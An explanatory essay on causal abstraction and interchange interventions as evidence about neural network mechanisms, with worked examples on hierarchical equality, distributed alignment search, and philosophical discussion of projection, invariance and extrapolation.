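# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as evidence that model mechanisms generalize

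## How can one test whether a network implements a given algorithm?

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed and a simple description of the same system. It holds when interventions on the detailed system have the effects that the simple description predicts. For a neural network, the detailed description is the network itself, with its weights and activations (the numbers its units take on while it processes an input), and the simple description is an algorithm that a person can read. The main experimental tool is the interchange intervention, in which an experimenter copies part of the network's internal state on one input into its processing of another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

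Behaviour alone is seldom enough to identify the algorithm a network uses, because many algorithms give the same answers to the same inputs. Researchers hope that knowing the algorithm will help them predict, better than past answers alone would, how the model will behave on new inputs or after more training, and perhaps how other models will behave. Whether it can depends first on what the experiments establish about the algorithm.

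*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three digits. Suppose the network adds the first two digits, stores their sum at some location, and then adds the third. To test this, we can run it on (1, 2, 3) while overwriting that location with the activations it has on (4, 5, 6). The output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input. If the location held only the first digit, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The intervention can therefore distinguish these two hypotheses, even though they predict the same output on every ordinary sum.

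### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose units are the variables and whose weights determine the functions. An algorithm with named intermediate steps is also a causal model. The proposed algorithm, written as a small causal model with interpretable variables, is called the high-level model, and the network is called the low-level model.

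The running example is hierarchical equality, a task from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) that psychologists use to study relational reasoning in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and no for (A, B, C, C). The obvious algorithm has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, and two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1 = A_2$ and 0 otherwise, and $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$. The output $C$ is 1, meaning yes, if $B_1 = B_2$.

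An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. Setting $B_2$ to 1 cuts it off from $A_3$ and $A_4$, while everything downstream runs as before. In an interchange intervention the constant comes from a second run. Call the input being processed the base, $b$, and the other input the source, $s$. Then, for a model $M$ and a variable or set of variables $X$,

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, X) = \text{the output of } M_{X \leftarrow X(s)} \text{ on } b,$$

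where $X(s)$ is the value $X$ takes when $M$ processes $s$. The operation is the same for the network and for the algorithm, which is what makes the two comparable.

### The consistency condition

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires an alignment map. The map assigns each high-level variable $X$ of the algorithm a group of network units $\Pi_X$ and a function $\pi_X$ that translates the group's activations into a value of $X$. No unit belongs to more than one group, and some may belong to none. Together, the functions $\pi_X$ yield a translation $\tau$ from whole states of the network to whole states of the algorithm, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm.

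There are now two routes from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm. One can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the state that results. Or one can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm under it. The algorithm abstracts the network if both routes always end in the same place:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}) \quad \text{for every intervention } i \text{ that } \omega \text{ covers.}$$

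Here $L_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all variables once the computation has finished.

The condition predates its use on neural networks. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models at different levels of detail consistently describe the same system, and called this relation an exact transformation. Their models are probabilistic, and in the notation of *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), the requirement is $\mathbb{P}^{i}_{\tau(X)} = \mathbb{P}^{\omega(i)}_{Y}$. This means that the translated distribution under an intervention equals the simpler model's distribution under the translated intervention. The requirement puts few limits on the choice of translation. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, considered a series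 of notions, ending with constructive abstraction, which also requires the low-level variables to fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as the strongest notion in Beckers and Halpern's paper and highlights its use for AI models. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to neural networks in 2021, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction*, which was published in a journal in 2025.

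The experimenter's choice of unit groups and input translation determines the functions $\pi_X$ for the intermediate variables, so nobody has to guess them. Each $\pi_X$ maps the activations a group has on an input to the value the algorithm's variable has on that input. If two inputs produce identical activations in a group but the algorithm assigns the variable different values, the abstraction does not hold under that alignment.

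### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard construct a thirteen-unit network that satisfies the condition for hierarchical equality and is small enough to work through by hand. It has four inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1, followed by two hidden layers of four units each and one output unit. Every unit after the inputs applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

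The first hidden layer computes differences within each pair:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2,\; x_2 - x_1,\; x_3 - x_4,\; x_4 - x_3).$$

If the first two inputs are equal, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero. If not, one of them is positive. Write $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$ for the size of the gap within each pair. The second hidden layer is then

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2,\; d_2 - d_1,\; d_1,\; d_2),$$

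and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4).$$

An output of zero means yes, and any positive output means no. The minus signs are needed because an input whose pairs are both different should give zero. With −0.99 in the last two places, the sum for that input is −1.98, which ReLU turns into zero. With +0.99, the output would be 1.98, which wrongly means no.

The alignment pairs $B_1$ with the group $\{h_1, h_2\}$, and $B_1$ is 1 when the two activations are equal. It pairs $B_2$ with $\{h_3, h_4\}$ in the same way. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

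The base input is (1, 1, 0, 1). The values in the first pair match and those in the second differ, so the right answer is no. The first layer gives (0, 0, 0, 1) and the second gives (0, 1, 0, 1), so the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The table shows this run and two interchange interventions on it.

| Run on base (1, 1, 0, 1) | First layer | Second layer | Output $y$ | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
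| No intervention | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no | no |
| $h_1, h_2$ from source (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | yes | yes |
| $h_3, h_4$ from source (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no | no |

In the first intervention, the correct answer is no for both the base and the source. The algorithm predicts that the swap will change the answer to yes, because the swap sets $B_1$ to "different" and the base already has "different" for $B_2$. The network does answer yes. The second intervention tests whether the answer stays the same when the algorithm says it should. It replaces activations of (0, 1) in the base with (1, 0) from the source, but both translate to "different". The algorithm therefore predicts that the answer will stay no, even though the source's answer is yes, and the network still answers no.

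Two successes are an anecdote, so one counts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For one variable $X$ and a set of inputs $I$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|I|^2} \sum_{b, s \in I} \mathbf{1}\big[\tau(\mathrm{IntInv}(L, b, s, \Pi_X)) = \mathrm{IntInv}(H, \tau(b), \tau(s), X)\big],$$

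where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. The sixteen possible inputs make 256 ordered pairs of base and source. After a swap for $B_1$, the gap $d_1$ comes from the source and $d_2$ from the base. The output is zero exactly when those two gaps are both 0 or both 1, which is the comparison the algorithm makes. All 256 interventions therefore agree and the IIA is 1. The same reasoning covers $B_2$, as well as the 4,096 interventions that replace both variables from two separate sources.

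A small mistake in the alignment changes the score a good deal. Suppose $B_1$ is aligned with $h_1$ alone. That unit is positive only when $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, so it is zero for a source that begins (0, 1), just as it is when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal. Copying it from such a source therefore doesn't transfer the information that the two values differ. The network and the algorithm then agree on 176 of the 256 pairs, an IIA of about 0.69. Neither has changed, and the network still answers all sixteen ordinary inputs correctly, so an IIA depends on the alignment as well as on the network and the algorithm.

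Whether the network implements the algorithm also depends on the set of inputs considered. The formulas accept any real numbers, and for most of them the network still compares relations correctly. But it fails if the numbers differ within both pairs and one difference is more than 199 times the other. On (200, 0, 1, 0) the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means no, while the algorithm's output is yes. A perfect score on the sixteen binary inputs does not reveal this failure.

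### Partial matches

Trained networks rarely reach an IIA of 1, and a network can fall short of it even when it classifies every input correctly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example of a network with two hidden units that computes logical "and". Each hidden unit should carry one input, but it also picks up a little of the other: the first is 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the second is 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. One intervention runs the network on the base (false, true) and copies in the first unit's value from the source (true, false). The algorithm then has "true" for both variables and predicts "true", but the network adds 0.45 and 0.5 to get 0.95 and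 outputs "false". Six of the 32 interventions fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25%.

In the same paper, the network is then trained on interventions as well as ordinary inputs. One small weight update raises the IIA to 100% and leaves the network's behaviour on the four inputs unchanged. The networks before and after the update therefore have identical input-output tables, but only the updated one has the algorithm as an abstraction, and no behavioural test on those inputs could distinguish them. Behavioural accuracy is the special case of IIA in which base and source are always the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the score is the share of correct answers.

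An IIA of 81.25% means that the network's output agrees with the algorithm's on 81.25% of the interventions tested. This is one way to measure approximate abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define with three choices left open: a measure of distance between the translated network state and the algorithm's state, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the distances. IIA measures distance by whether the outputs agree, and takes the average. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019), which introduced the graded notion, uses the largest distance instead. The two can differ sharply. An IIA of 0.98 might reflect a few scattered errors, or one kind of input on which the algorithm is wrong. The average can be the same in both cases, and the maximum shows only that a failure occurred, so anyone who wants to predict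 behaviour on a particular kind of input also needs to know where the failures are. The average also depends on the distribution of interventions, and in large models experimenters can only sample input pairs because the full set is too big to run.

### Rotations and distributed alignment search

The hand-built network keeps each variable in its own units, but networks trained by gradient descent seldom do. They tend to spread each variable over many units and to use each unit for several variables. An experimenter who swaps whole units will then move parts of several variables at once and wrongly conclude that the algorithm is absent.

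*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that has two hidden units. This network also computes "and", but its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the units sum to more than 1.8. The hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source input (1, 1). Copying the first unit's activation from the source into the base gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm predicts "true". The intervention works if both activation vectors are first rotated back by 20 degrees, which recovers the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88 and produces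 "true". The network does encode the algorithm's variables, but along directions that combine the two units.

Rotating loses no information, because it can be reversed. It also preserves the properties that make interventions informative: setting two different rotated coordinates gives the same result in either order, and setting one coordinate twice leaves only the second setting in force. Geiger, Harding and Icard build this into their definition of implementation, under which a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some permitted, reversible change of variables. Researchers disagree about which changes to permit, including whether to allow non-linear ones, and the choice has large consequences.

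In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that the 2023 paper introduced, learns it:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at a chosen layer.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix $R$.
3. In the rotated base vector, replace a chosen block of coordinates with those of the source. This block is the subspace that should hold the causal variable.
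4. Rotate back and let the rest of the network run. With $P$ for the matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and zeroes the others, the new activations are $R^{-1}\big((I - P)Rh_b + PRh_s\big)$.
5. Compare the output with the counterfactual label, which is the output of the algorithm when its variable takes the source value. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the error, and repeat over many pairs.

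The network's weights stay frozen, so the search can change only the alignment. The coordinates outside the block keep their base values. If the algorithm's variables cover everything that matters to the task, the leftover subspace should have no influence on behaviour, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it that way.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples, with each object represented by a random vector. At the first hidden layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both equality variables. A brute-force search over groups of neighbouring units reached at most 0.60. Restricting the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of whole units gave 0.73, so the brute-force search had missed a better unit-by-unit alignment. The interventions also distinguished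 this algorithm from a rival that gives the same answers but stores the first object's identity and computes everything else in the last step. The rival scored at most 0.55, close to the chance level of 0.50.

The result needs two qualifications. First, the scores come from the same interventions DAS used to fit the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. Later work, such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), scores the alignment on interventions held out from the fitting, which is safer. Second, DAS may be powerful enough to find an alignment in a network that never learned the algorithm. When Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained random networks, it failed in small ones, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

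A perfect IIA also doesn't always show what a subspace contains. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, a language model, after training it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence pairs differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". A further rotation split that subspace almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into two parts, one for each word's identity. The subspace therefore held the two words, and copying both also copied the relation between them. On the equality network, the same check scored at chance (0.51), so that subspace held the relation itself.

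An IIA score should be compared with both a random baseline and the model's own accuracy on the task. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended DAS to learn the size of the subspace too, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca was told to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds. The paper compared four algorithms that all solve this task. With a random rotation, IIA was already about 0.50 for two of the algorithms and 0.60 for the other two, because many swaps do not change the right answer. Alpaca itself got 85% of the prices right, which largely limits how high any alignment can score. The two algorithms that check the price against the bounds reached that limit. The other two, one based on the distance from the midpoint and one on the interval as a single unit, peaked at about 0.72. Given a baseline of 0.60 and a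 limit of 0.85, that score looks more like a failure than partial support.

### Probes, circuits and abstractions

Probing results often appear alongside causal abstraction results, but they support a weaker claim. A probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond represents nothing.

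In the hand-built equality network, the second-layer unit $g_3$ equals the gap $d_1$, so a probe could read the relation within pair one from it without error. But the units $g_1$ and $g_2$ also carry information about that gap. When only $g_3$ is swapped between inputs, the output matches the algorithm's prediction in just 160 of 256 cases. The network uses $g_3$, and the probe correctly identifies what it contains, but $g_3$ does not play the role that $B_1$ plays in the algorithm.

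A circuit claim is about where in a network a behaviour is produced. If the network is drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is a subgraph that produces the behaviour. Researchers look for circuits with the operation described above, which they usually call activation patching. In Millière and Buckner's example, one records a model's activations on "The capital of France is" and then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", replacing one component's activations with the recorded ones. If the output changes from Berlin to Paris, that component matters. Researchers repeat this across components to identify the circuit.

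The hypothesis under test is different. The patching result implicates a component but does not establish what it computes. An abstraction claim must specify a variable and its values, and it then implies a prediction for every pair of inputs. If the component holds "the country in question", then copying its activations from a prompt about Japan into a question about a capital should produce Tokyo, and copying them from the France prompt into a question about Germany's official language should produce French. For some pairs, the prediction is that nothing will change, as in the third row of the table above. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where", because one first specifies the algorithm and then searches for where its variables are in the network.

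The two claims can also cover different parts of one network. Any circuit for hierarchical equality in the hand-built network must include units of the second hidden layer, since the output depends on the inputs only through them, but the algorithm has no variable for that layer. Conversely, a full list of units and connections could be correct without mentioning sameness. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues include circuit analysis in their theory by treating it as abstraction by a high-level model with only three variables, so the two kinds of claim differ in degree. A hypothesis about only which parts matter makes few predictions that an experiment could contradict, whereas a hypothesis about what each part computes makes a prediction for every input its variables can describe, including inputs that no one has tested.

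## Why might a mechanism support projection where a behavioural correlation does not?

Rules that fit the same record of past answers can give different answers for cases outside it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with emeralds. Suppose every emerald examined before some time $t$ was green. Call a thing "grue" if it was examined before $t$ and is green, or if it was not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald in the record is then both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colours for any emerald first examined after $t$.

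We cannot dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. Call a thing "bleen" if someone examined it before $t$ and it is blue, or if nobody did and it is green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains that a person whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention $t$ to define "green". Goodman's own answer was that we project the better entrenched predicates, meaning those that people have used most in past predictions. That favours "green", but it gives little guidance about the quantities inside a neural network, which have no such history.

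The same difficulty arises when testing a model. If a network solves every equality problem in a test, it may answer correctly for all symbols or only for symbols like the tested ones. More problems with the same symbols cannot distinguish these hypotheses.

### Invariant relations

Goodman also distinguished lawlike generalizations from accidental ones. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the other men there are. The philosopher James Woodward offers an experimental way to draw a similar distinction. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), he argued that explanations must appeal to generalizations that are invariant, meaning stable under certain kinds of change.

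The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) defines causation and invariance in terms of interventions. $C$ causes $E$ if some possible intervention on $C$ would change $E$ or its probability. The intervention must affect $E$ only through $C$, as in a well-run randomized experiment. A relation $E = f(C)$ is invariant under the interventions on $C$ for which $f$ still gives the right value of $E$.

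An invariant relation should project further than a correlation because it fails only under changes that affect the relation itself, while a correlation can fail whenever the surrounding causes change. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm only while air pressure drives both the needle and the weather. Pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. The relation between air pressure and the needle holds whatever causes the pressure to change, so it still holds when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, where low pressure no longer means a storm.

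Invariance has limits, though. Hooke's law, $F = -kX$, gives the force of a spring stretched by a length $X$, but only until the spring stretches too far and breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range of masses and distances, but it also fails where general relativistic effects become important. To project a relation responsibly, one needs some idea of where it stops holding.

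When both pairs differ, the thirteen-unit equality network from the previous section fails once the gap within one pair is more than 199 times the gap within the other. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate this limit without ever having seen the network make a mistake. But the high-level algorithm omits the weights, and its variables record only whether two objects match, not the size of the gap between them, so the limit cannot be predicted from the algorithm alone.

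Woodward's account also distinguishes invariance from scope, the number of systems to which a generalization applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a neural circuit found in one kind of animal. Finding the same circuit in other animals would widen the scope of generalizations about it, but would not tell us more about how the first circuit works. Conversely, thorough interventions on one artificial neural network can show what its behaviour depends on without showing whether any other network works the same way.

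### The argument from abstraction

The argument from a causal abstraction to behaviour on new inputs has four premises:

1. On the studied inputs, interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts.
2. On the new inputs, the network computes the same variables, so that the aligned activations take the values the algorithm assigns.
3. On the new inputs, later steps use those variables in the same way.
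4. On the new inputs, no other pathway dominates the output.

The conclusion is that the network's answers on the new inputs will match the algorithm's. This follows from premises 2, 3 and 4 alone. Premise 1 matters because it is the one that an interchange experiment on the studied inputs establishes, and any confidence in the others has to come from it or from further evidence.

The strongest argument for projecting from a mechanism is that the later layers of a network depend on the input only through the activations they receive. For any chosen layer, the output can be written as $y = F(h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is the complete set of activations at that layer on input $x$, and $F$ is the fixed function computed by the rest of the network. If an unfamiliar input produces activations that an experimenter has already tested, the output must be the one already observed. Interchange interventions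 widen the set of tested activations. A thousand inputs give a thousand ordinary states at the layer, but they also give a million ordered pairs of base and source, many of which combine one variable's value with surrounding activations that it never had in an ordinary run. A tester who has only inputs and outputs can tell that an input is new but has no comparable way to tell whether the difference matters.

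This gives premise 3 good support, because the experiment directly measures how later steps respond to each value of a variable across many settings of everything else. New inputs may still push the other activations outside the tested region, which would weaken the support.

The evidence partly supports premise 4. If setting the variable reliably controls the output, no other pathway overrides it on the studied inputs. But a pathway that was inactive on all those inputs would not affect the results. For example, if one added a branch to the equality network that forces the answer "yes" whenever a particular new symbol appears, the network's IIA on the old symbols would not change.

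Premise 2 has the least support. In the usual experiment, the experimenter copies values only from studied inputs. The results therefore show what happens once the location holds "same", but not whether an unfamiliar pair of matching objects would put "same" there.

### Two systems that pass the same tests

Suppose the training and test problems all use the symbols A, B, C and D. One system compares the two symbols in each pair and then compares the two results. The other looks up each pair in a stored table that marks each of the sixteen ordered pairs of these symbols "same" or "different". It treats any pair missing from the table as "different", and then compares the two results.

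The systems agree on all 256 problems and under interchange interventions. For each of the 65,536 ordered combinations of base and source, copying the result for either the first or the second pair from source to base changes the output of both systems exactly as the algorithm predicts. Both systems therefore have an IIA of 1, and the algorithm is a causal abstraction of both on these inputs. We now introduce two new symbols, E and F.

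| Problem | Right answer | System that compares | System with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, B, B) | yes | yes | yes |
| (A, A, E, E) | yes | yes | no |
| (A, B, E, E) | no | no | yes |
| (A, B, E, F) | yes | yes | yes |

The table system gets the last problem right by luck, since "different" is the correct result for (E, F). It fails whenever exactly one pair consists of two identical new symbols.

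Interchange interventions that include the new symbols can identify the faulty step. The table system wrongly answers "no" on the base input (A, A, E, E). If we replace its second-pair result with the one from (A, B, C, C), which is "same", the answer changes to "yes". The final comparison therefore works on this problem, and the fault is in the lookup before it. This means that premise 3 of the argument holds but premise 2 fails.

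Goodman's problem therefore also arises inside the network. The candidate variables "the two symbols are the same" and "the two symbols are the same and in the table" have identical values on every problem made from A to D, so interchange experiments on those problems confirm both equally. But a researcher with access to the network can also examine how the variable gets its value, an option that someone studying emeralds lacks. A subtraction and a list of sixteen entries are different computations, and a researcher who finds the subtraction can see that it will treat E like any other symbol. The high-level model does not contain this evidence, because it has no variables between the symbols and the result of the comparison.

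Interchange experiments do rule out some lookup tables. A system could memorize all 256 problems by giving each one its own unit with a stored answer. No group of those units would carry the relation within one pair, so swapping groups between runs would often activate two units or none, and the outputs would not follow the algorithm. A high score at that layer would therefore be evidence against this kind of memorization, though it could not rule out the table of pairs.

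### Native encodings and further learning

In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues discuss a child who solves equality problems made of shapes and faces, and who can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she has learned the general algorithm, she should also succeed on problems made of shapes and arrows. If she fails, the internal state that researchers had read as "same" represents at best sameness within a limited domain.

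Geiger and colleagues argue that implementation, in their permissive sense, is enough to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one system at one time. But researchers usually want to draw conclusions from a small sample of behaviour about the rest, or about the system after more learning, and the task often has no precise boundary. Geiger and colleagues hold that for these purposes the network must encode the algorithm in a way that is native to how it works, so that it can apply the same procedure to an open-ended range of inputs.

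An example from the same paper shows what a non-native encoding might look like. A circuit computes whether the first pair matches ($D_1$), then computes the final answer ($D_2$) directly from all four inputs. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches, but an observer can recover this, because the second pair matches exactly when $D_1$ equals $D_2$. Under this translation, the circuit counts as implementing the two-variable algorithm. But the interventions become complicated, because setting the algorithm's variable for the first pair means replacing the function that computes $D_2$, instead of overwriting a stored value as one ordinarily would.

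If the second pair contains arrows, the recovered variable does not help predict what the circuit will do, because the circuit never uses it to produce the answer. The answer depends entirely on how the four-input function handles arrows. If the circuit instead computed whether the second pair matched and passed the result on, one could check that step alone and have some reason to trust the rest.

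It is still unclear how to recognise a native encoding. Geiger and colleagues suggest that restricting alignments to linear maps is partly justified because later parts of a network can easily read information that a linear map recovers, but they expect some networks to need more complicated maps. If the maps are unrestricted, requiring a native encoding excludes almost nothing, since a theorem shows that nearly any algorithm for a task can then match nearly any network that solves it.

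One reason to expect general algorithms is that people and trained networks both tend to learn in ways that favour short descriptions, and a rule for sameness is shorter than a long list of pairs. Some evidence suggests that networks begin to generalize when a compact procedure replaces memorized answers. This tendency also bears on Goodman's problem, because it gives a reason to prefer "same" over "same and in the table" that doesn't depend on the history of our words. But it only supports an expectation about what training usually produces, and on everything tested, a system that looks up pairs in a table can score the same as one that applies the rule.

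Predicting how further training will change a system requires knowing how it learns. Suppose we train each of the two systems above on one more example, (A, A, E, E) with the answer "yes". The comparing system already answers correctly, so there is nothing to correct. The table system might add one entry for (E, E) and still fail on (A, A, F, F). Or it might change its default from "different" to "same". It would then solve (A, A, F, F) but fail on (A, A, E, F), which it used to get right. The table system's current algorithm is the same in either case, so knowing it isn't enough to predict which change will occur. For such cases, Geiger and colleagues therefore ask for a causal explanation that covers the system over time, including how it adapts.

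### Strength of evidence and range of application

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, approach the same problem from statistics. They argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalize because researchers use evidence for one kind of causal claim to support another kind. They classify both evidence and claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder (association, intervention and counterfactual). Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

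A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations provides evidence on the rung of association. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the answer. Evidence on the rung of intervention comes from replacing the activations and measuring how the rate of refusal changes. A change shows that the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it is the only mechanism for refusal or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a jailbreak that succeeded. The answer applies to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the parts of the model interact.

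In this classification, interchange experiments belong on the rung of intervention, since they test whether a pattern holds across many pairs of inputs. The counterfactual rung may not be far above it for a network. If the computation is deterministic, an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which nobody can do with a patient in a clinical trial. But this makes no difference to projection, because causal evidence from either rung is still only about the prompts that were studied.

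The theory of transportability deals with the remaining step. It specifies when a causal effect measured in one population is valid for another. In a simple case, the two populations differ only in how common certain conditions $z$ are, and the effect in the new population is

$$P^*(y \mid do(h)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(h), z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $do(h)$ means that the experimenter sets the activations to $h$, and the asterisk marks the new population. Suppose that copying a variable has the predicted effect on 95% of short prompts and 20% of long ones. If 90% of the test prompts are short, the measured success rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5%. If only 20% of the prompts in later use are short, the rate will be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 35%. An experimenter who measured the two kinds of prompt separately can calculate this in advance, but the 87.5% average alone is not enough to do so.

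The formula assumes that the effect within each kind of prompt stays the same and that prompt length is the only difference that matters. These assumptions serve much the same purpose as premises 2 to 4. They may not hold, but once they are stated, an experimenter knows what to check. Joshi and colleagues observe that most interpretability research has not yet adopted these tools, and propose using them to predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will affect.

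They also had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the rung of each paper's method with the rung that its wording suggests. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) could be read as stronger than the method supports. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two for 23. In a typical one-rung gap, a paper reports that changing some components altered the output and then calls them "the circuit" for the behaviour.

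The share falls to 47% if one discounts claims whose gap rests only on a definite article or a conventional verb. The seven models that classified the claims agreed only moderately on the rung of the wording (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the sample was not random. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a measure of unreliable findings, since a claim can be worded too strongly and still be true. The figure also does not measure failures to generalize. It is relevant here because terms such as "encodes" and "the mechanism" are poor guides to how far a result should project, so a reader has to look at which interventions the researchers ran and on which inputs.

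### The extrapolator's circle

Premises 2 to 4 are all about the new inputs, so it may be unclear what the studied inputs contribute. Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries*, calls this problem the extrapolator's circle when it arises in sciences that extrapolate from one population to another. Tests on mice are informative about humans only if the relevant mechanism is similar in both. But if finding that out requires studying the mechanism in humans, the mice seem unnecessary. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, reviews the book with language models in mind and argues that many problems in language model research are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

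The circularity is especially severe for neural networks. To check whether a network computes the right variables on a new input, one has to run it on that input, and then one can observe its answer directly instead of predicting it from the mechanism.

*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research, addresses how to justify extrapolating from a model to a target when the two differ in relevant ways and information about the target is limited. It proposes comparative process tracing, which roughly means learning the mechanism in the model and then comparing the target with it only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. This still requires some knowledge of the target, but much less than a full study would.

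The equality task shows how much knowing the mechanism can reduce testing. Adding E and F creates 1,040 new problems, raising the total from 256 to 1,296, but only 20 new ordered pairs, raising that total from 16 to 36. If the network first judges each pair and then compares the judgements, it only needs to be tested on how it judges each new pair in each of the two positions. This takes 40 problems, each combining a new pair with (A, A). If the network solves those, it will also solve the other 1,000 new problems.

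All 40 tests are ordinary behavioural tests. The mechanism gives a reason to think that 40 are enough, but that reason fails if the new symbols activate a different pathway. Needing fewer tests also helps little when a computer can run 1,040 problems in a second. It becomes valuable when there are too many new inputs to test, when nobody knows the right answers, or when nobody wants to provoke the behaviour of interest.

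### Proxy tasks and varied testing

A different objection is that a claim about mechanism is unnecessary. In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach. Joshi and colleagues summarize it as choosing proxy tasks on which success would bring researchers closer to their ultimate goal, and judging methods by their results on those tasks. If a monitoring tool detects deception in a realistic test, we have some reason to trust it, even if no one can describe the algorithm behind it.

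Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if the proxy rules out explanations that would succeed on it but fail on the real goal. They cite classifiers that failed when the type of data changed. These classifiers were built on the features of sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable parts. The reply is sound, but the same requirement applies to evidence about mechanisms. The table system passes every interchange test on the old symbols and fails on the new ones, so an experiment on internal states can be too narrow, just as a proxy can. A pragmatist can also build changes of data into the proxy. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much effort each approach takes, and whether knowing the mechanism leads researchers to better tests than they would otherwise have thought of.

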